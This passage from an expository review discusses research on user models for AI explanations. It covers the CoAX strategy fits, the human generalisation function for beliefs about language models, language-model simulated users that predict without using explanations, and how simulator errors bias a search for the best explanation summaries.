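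Some explanation formats make a user's method easier to predict by leaving less choice. Showing the direction of each attribute's influence seems to lead almost everyone to add up the evidence. With such a format, an explainer may not have to find out which strategy each person prefers. Policy summaries leave users far more choice, because they show examples but not how to combine them.

### Whether CoAX predicts individuals

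The list of strategies passed a test on new people, since the 20 students and 335 online participants were separate groups. Bin Rawshan and colleagues did not test the model of each individual on new answers. They chose the strategy and settings that best fitted the 18 answers from a session, then measured the fit on those same answers. The table shows the average results, with the negative log-likelihood given per answer.

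| Explanation | Fit per answer: coin | Fit per answer: best baseline | Fit per answer: CoAX | BIC: coin | BIC: best baseline | BIC: CoAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 25.0 | 26.7 | 26.0 |
| Importance | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 25.0 | 27.0 | 25.8 |
| Attribution | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 25.0 | 21.3 | 25.7 |

Lower numbers are better, and the values for a coin flip follow from the two formulas. CoAX fits the answers best in every row, but with only 18 answers, the penalty for its settings cancels the advantage. Its average BIC is slightly worse than a coin flip's for all three types of explanation. For attribution explanations, a small neural network does clearly better.

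These scores mean that 18 answers are too few to establish which strategy a particular person uses and how they apply it. People didn't answer at random, since simulated users as a group had almost the same pattern of accuracy as people (r = 0.99). A program that asked a few questions before choosing a summary would also have too little evidence, unless its questions separated the strategies sharply, as the question about cell 4 did in the corridor.

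Everyone completed two sessions, so the researchers could have tested individual predictions directly by inferring each person's strategy from the first session and using it to predict their answers in the second. Instead, they fitted each session separately.

### Learning how people generalise from their answers

Another approach is to collect many examples of people extrapolating and train a program to predict the next one, without a theory of how people extrapolate. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, did this for people's beliefs about what language models can do. Their "human generalisation function", b(x | x′, f), is how likely a person thinks language model f is to answer question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′.

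In the survey, people estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to another question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic, and the researchers collected 18,972 responses. Most random pairs of questions didn't change people's minds. For example, seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy should not affect whether people expect it to do arithmetic. The researchers therefore used a program to select more pairs that probably would change people's minds.

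Vafa and colleagues then trained several programs to predict whether people would revise their estimate, and tested them on 492 new pairs with at least eight responses each. They scored the programs by AUC, the probability that a program ranks a pair that changed people's minds above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored highest, at 0.81. A program that used only whether the first answer was correct and whether both questions came from the same task scored 0.69.

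GPT-4 scored only 0.64, but the comparison was uneven because GPT-4 had seen ten examples of people's responses, while BERT had been trained on more than 18,000. Still, the result shows that a more capable language model isn't automatically better at predicting people.

This test used new data, unlike the fits of CoXAM and CoAX. But it was probably easier than ordinary use, because the researchers chose the test pairs from the extremes of an earlier BERT model's predictions and left out the uncertain cases. BERT also predicts the majority's response, not an individual's, and doesn't show why people extrapolate as they do.

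### Why a more capable model can mislead people more

Vafa and colleagues use the function to show how a more capable AI system can serve people worse when its abilities don't follow the pattern they expect. In their example, one language model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic, but assumes that the second can handle all mathematics. The user therefore asks the first model only about arithmetic and always gets a correct answer. If the user asks the second model equally often about all three topics, a third of its answers will be wrong.

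To look for this effect in real systems, the researchers scored how well people's estimated beliefs matched the performance of eight language models:

score for one question = b if the model is right, and m × (1 − b) if it is wrong

They averaged the scores and divided by the highest possible value. The weight m is how much more a mistake matters than a correct answer. A user with weight m relies on the model only when their belief that it will answer correctly exceeds m/(1 + m), which is 50% for m = 1 and 99% for m = 99. GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.57) and worst at the 99% threshold (0.38). People apparently expected too much of GPT-4 on the questions it got wrong, and those questions affect the score most when m is high.

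The difference at the higher threshold was small, though. When mistakes carry nearly all the weight, the score is close to one minus people's average belief on the questions the model got wrong. That belief was about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca, a much weaker model that had the best score. The score is also divided by its highest possible value, so GPT-4 gets no credit for making fewer mistakes. The beliefs are BERT's estimates, based on a survey about unnamed models, so they leave out anything people had heard about GPT-4.

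The results therefore support the idea that a more capable model is not always more predictable, but they are weaker evidence of a large disadvantage for capable models. The pattern will also have changed as people gained experience with newer systems, as Vafa and colleagues anticipated.

### Simulated users that bypass the explanation

Surveys and user studies are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use language models to simulate users. They give the language model an explanation, ask it to predict the system's output, and compare explanations by how accurate its predictions become. But the language model can predict the output accurately without using the explanation.

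Poché and colleagues showed this with classifiers for tasks such as sorting biographies by profession or texts by emotion. Simulators often scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the class names. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier had got wrong, so these simulators must have correctly predicted at least 40% of its mistakes, perhaps because the same texts misled both.

Adding explanations raised the score slightly with three of the four language models tested, but tended to lower it with the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. Quite different explanations could have the same effect. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained the dentist class with relevant words such as "teeth", while another listed academic words such as "Professor" as evidence against the class. Simulators averaged 71.2% with either method.

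The simulators were generally less accurate when explicitly told to imitate the classifier. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, as with anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators mostly solved the classification task themselves, but they don't claim that the explanations went unused.

People who assume an AI system will judge as they do also make predictions without using its explanations, but a language model simulating users may draw on knowledge that the intended users lack. For example, a simulator that can already recognise a dentist's biography won't benefit from an explanation that would help users who can't.

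### Controls for simulated users

Researchers can compare scores with and without explanations. They can also replace the class names with labels such as "Class 0", so that the simulator can't solve the task directly and has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations.

But this also lets an uninformative explanation score well. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only named the predicted class, such as giving the concept "surgeon" as the reason for the prediction "surgeon". This reveals nothing about how the classifier works. But when the real class names were hidden, it revealed what the labels meant to the simulator, and it outscored every genuine concept-based explanation in the comparison. The researchers recommend including this explanation as a control. If a real explanation doesn't score higher, its score may come only from revealing the labels.

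They also recommend using several simulators, difficult or unfamiliar tasks, and more cases that the classifier gets wrong. Another useful control would be to substitute explanations of a different classifier that makes different mistakes. This should make a simulator less accurate if it relies on the explanations, but should have little effect if it ignores them.

The experiments used language models with up to 15 billion parameters and no extended reasoning. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they might also solve the task even more easily without them.

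### Simulated judges and people

Hong and Roth's study of language models' self-explanations allows a rare comparison between people and language models in the role of user. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 answered yes-or-no questions that required some general knowledge. The users saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a modified version, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

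Explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 31 percentage points for a weaker language-model judge and about 15 for a stronger one, but by only two for people. A researcher who tested the explanations only on language models would have greatly overestimated how much they help people.

The comparison between people and the judges isn't exact. People saw only GPT-4's explanations, for a sample of 50 original questions. They also had to guess every time, whereas the judges could apparently decline. Before seeing explanations, the weaker judge scored 41% on one type of modified question, which is below chance for a yes-or-no answer, probably because it sometimes declined to guess. Some of the judges' improvement may therefore come from answering more often.

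The judges also differed in which tests were informative. The weaker judge usually gained most when the modified question replaced a key word with a synonym or a broader term. Explanations were most consistently useful to the stronger judge when the question changed a quantifier, such as from "all" to "some". Neither judge showed a clear preference between step-by-step reasoning and a justification given after the answer.

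*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* also compares explanations that give a model's own reasoning with ones that describe which parts of the input mattered. A language model made the predictions in that experiment too, so any ranking of the explanations would need checking with people before an explainer relied on it.

### When a simulated user is a fair test

A simulated user can help an explainer choose between two explanations without predicting people's exact accuracy, as long as the explanation that makes it more accurate also makes people more accurate. In the HIV task, the simulated imitating user exaggerated the advantage of the imitation summary, but that summary was also the better one for people. In the gridworld, the simulated goal-inferring user was much more accurate with a summary that gave the goal-inferring participants no advantage.

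The ranking is more trustworthy if researchers have already compared the simulator with people on the same kind of explanation, and if the simulator's accuracy depends on what the explanation contains. The simulator should also start with roughly the same information as the users. If it has too much, it will undervalue explanations that teach the basics. With too little, it can overvalue an explanation, as when a simulated viewer with no memories of barns wrongly predicted that two photographs of flagpoles would change people's minds.

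A simulator's errors matter more when an explainer searches for the best explanation than when it compares two. Suppose an explainer has 100 summaries that would each give people an accuracy of 50%, and the simulator's estimates are off by random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The summary with the highest estimate will typically appear to give an accuracy of about 75%, although it is no better than the rest, because the search selects the summary that the simulator overrates most. A search therefore tends to create a new mismatch between the simulated user and the real one.

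A safer use of the simulator would be to discard poor explanations before testing a shortlist on people. Rawshan and colleagues recommend their own model for forming hypotheses, not for replacing user studies. CoAX has already produced some hypotheses. In its simulations, adding attributes made the AI system harder to predict without an explanation but easier with an attribution explanation. Nobody has yet checked this with people.

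There is even less evidence for policy summaries. None of these user models infers an agent's goals or was built to take a sequence of states and actions as input. An explainer could identify someone's method by asking a few questions about a practice agent, but should use the same kind of explanation in practice as in the real task, because the explanation can affect which method people use. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues removed attribution explanations from the screen, between 35% and 68% of those participants stopped adding up the evidence and went back to recalling similar cases.
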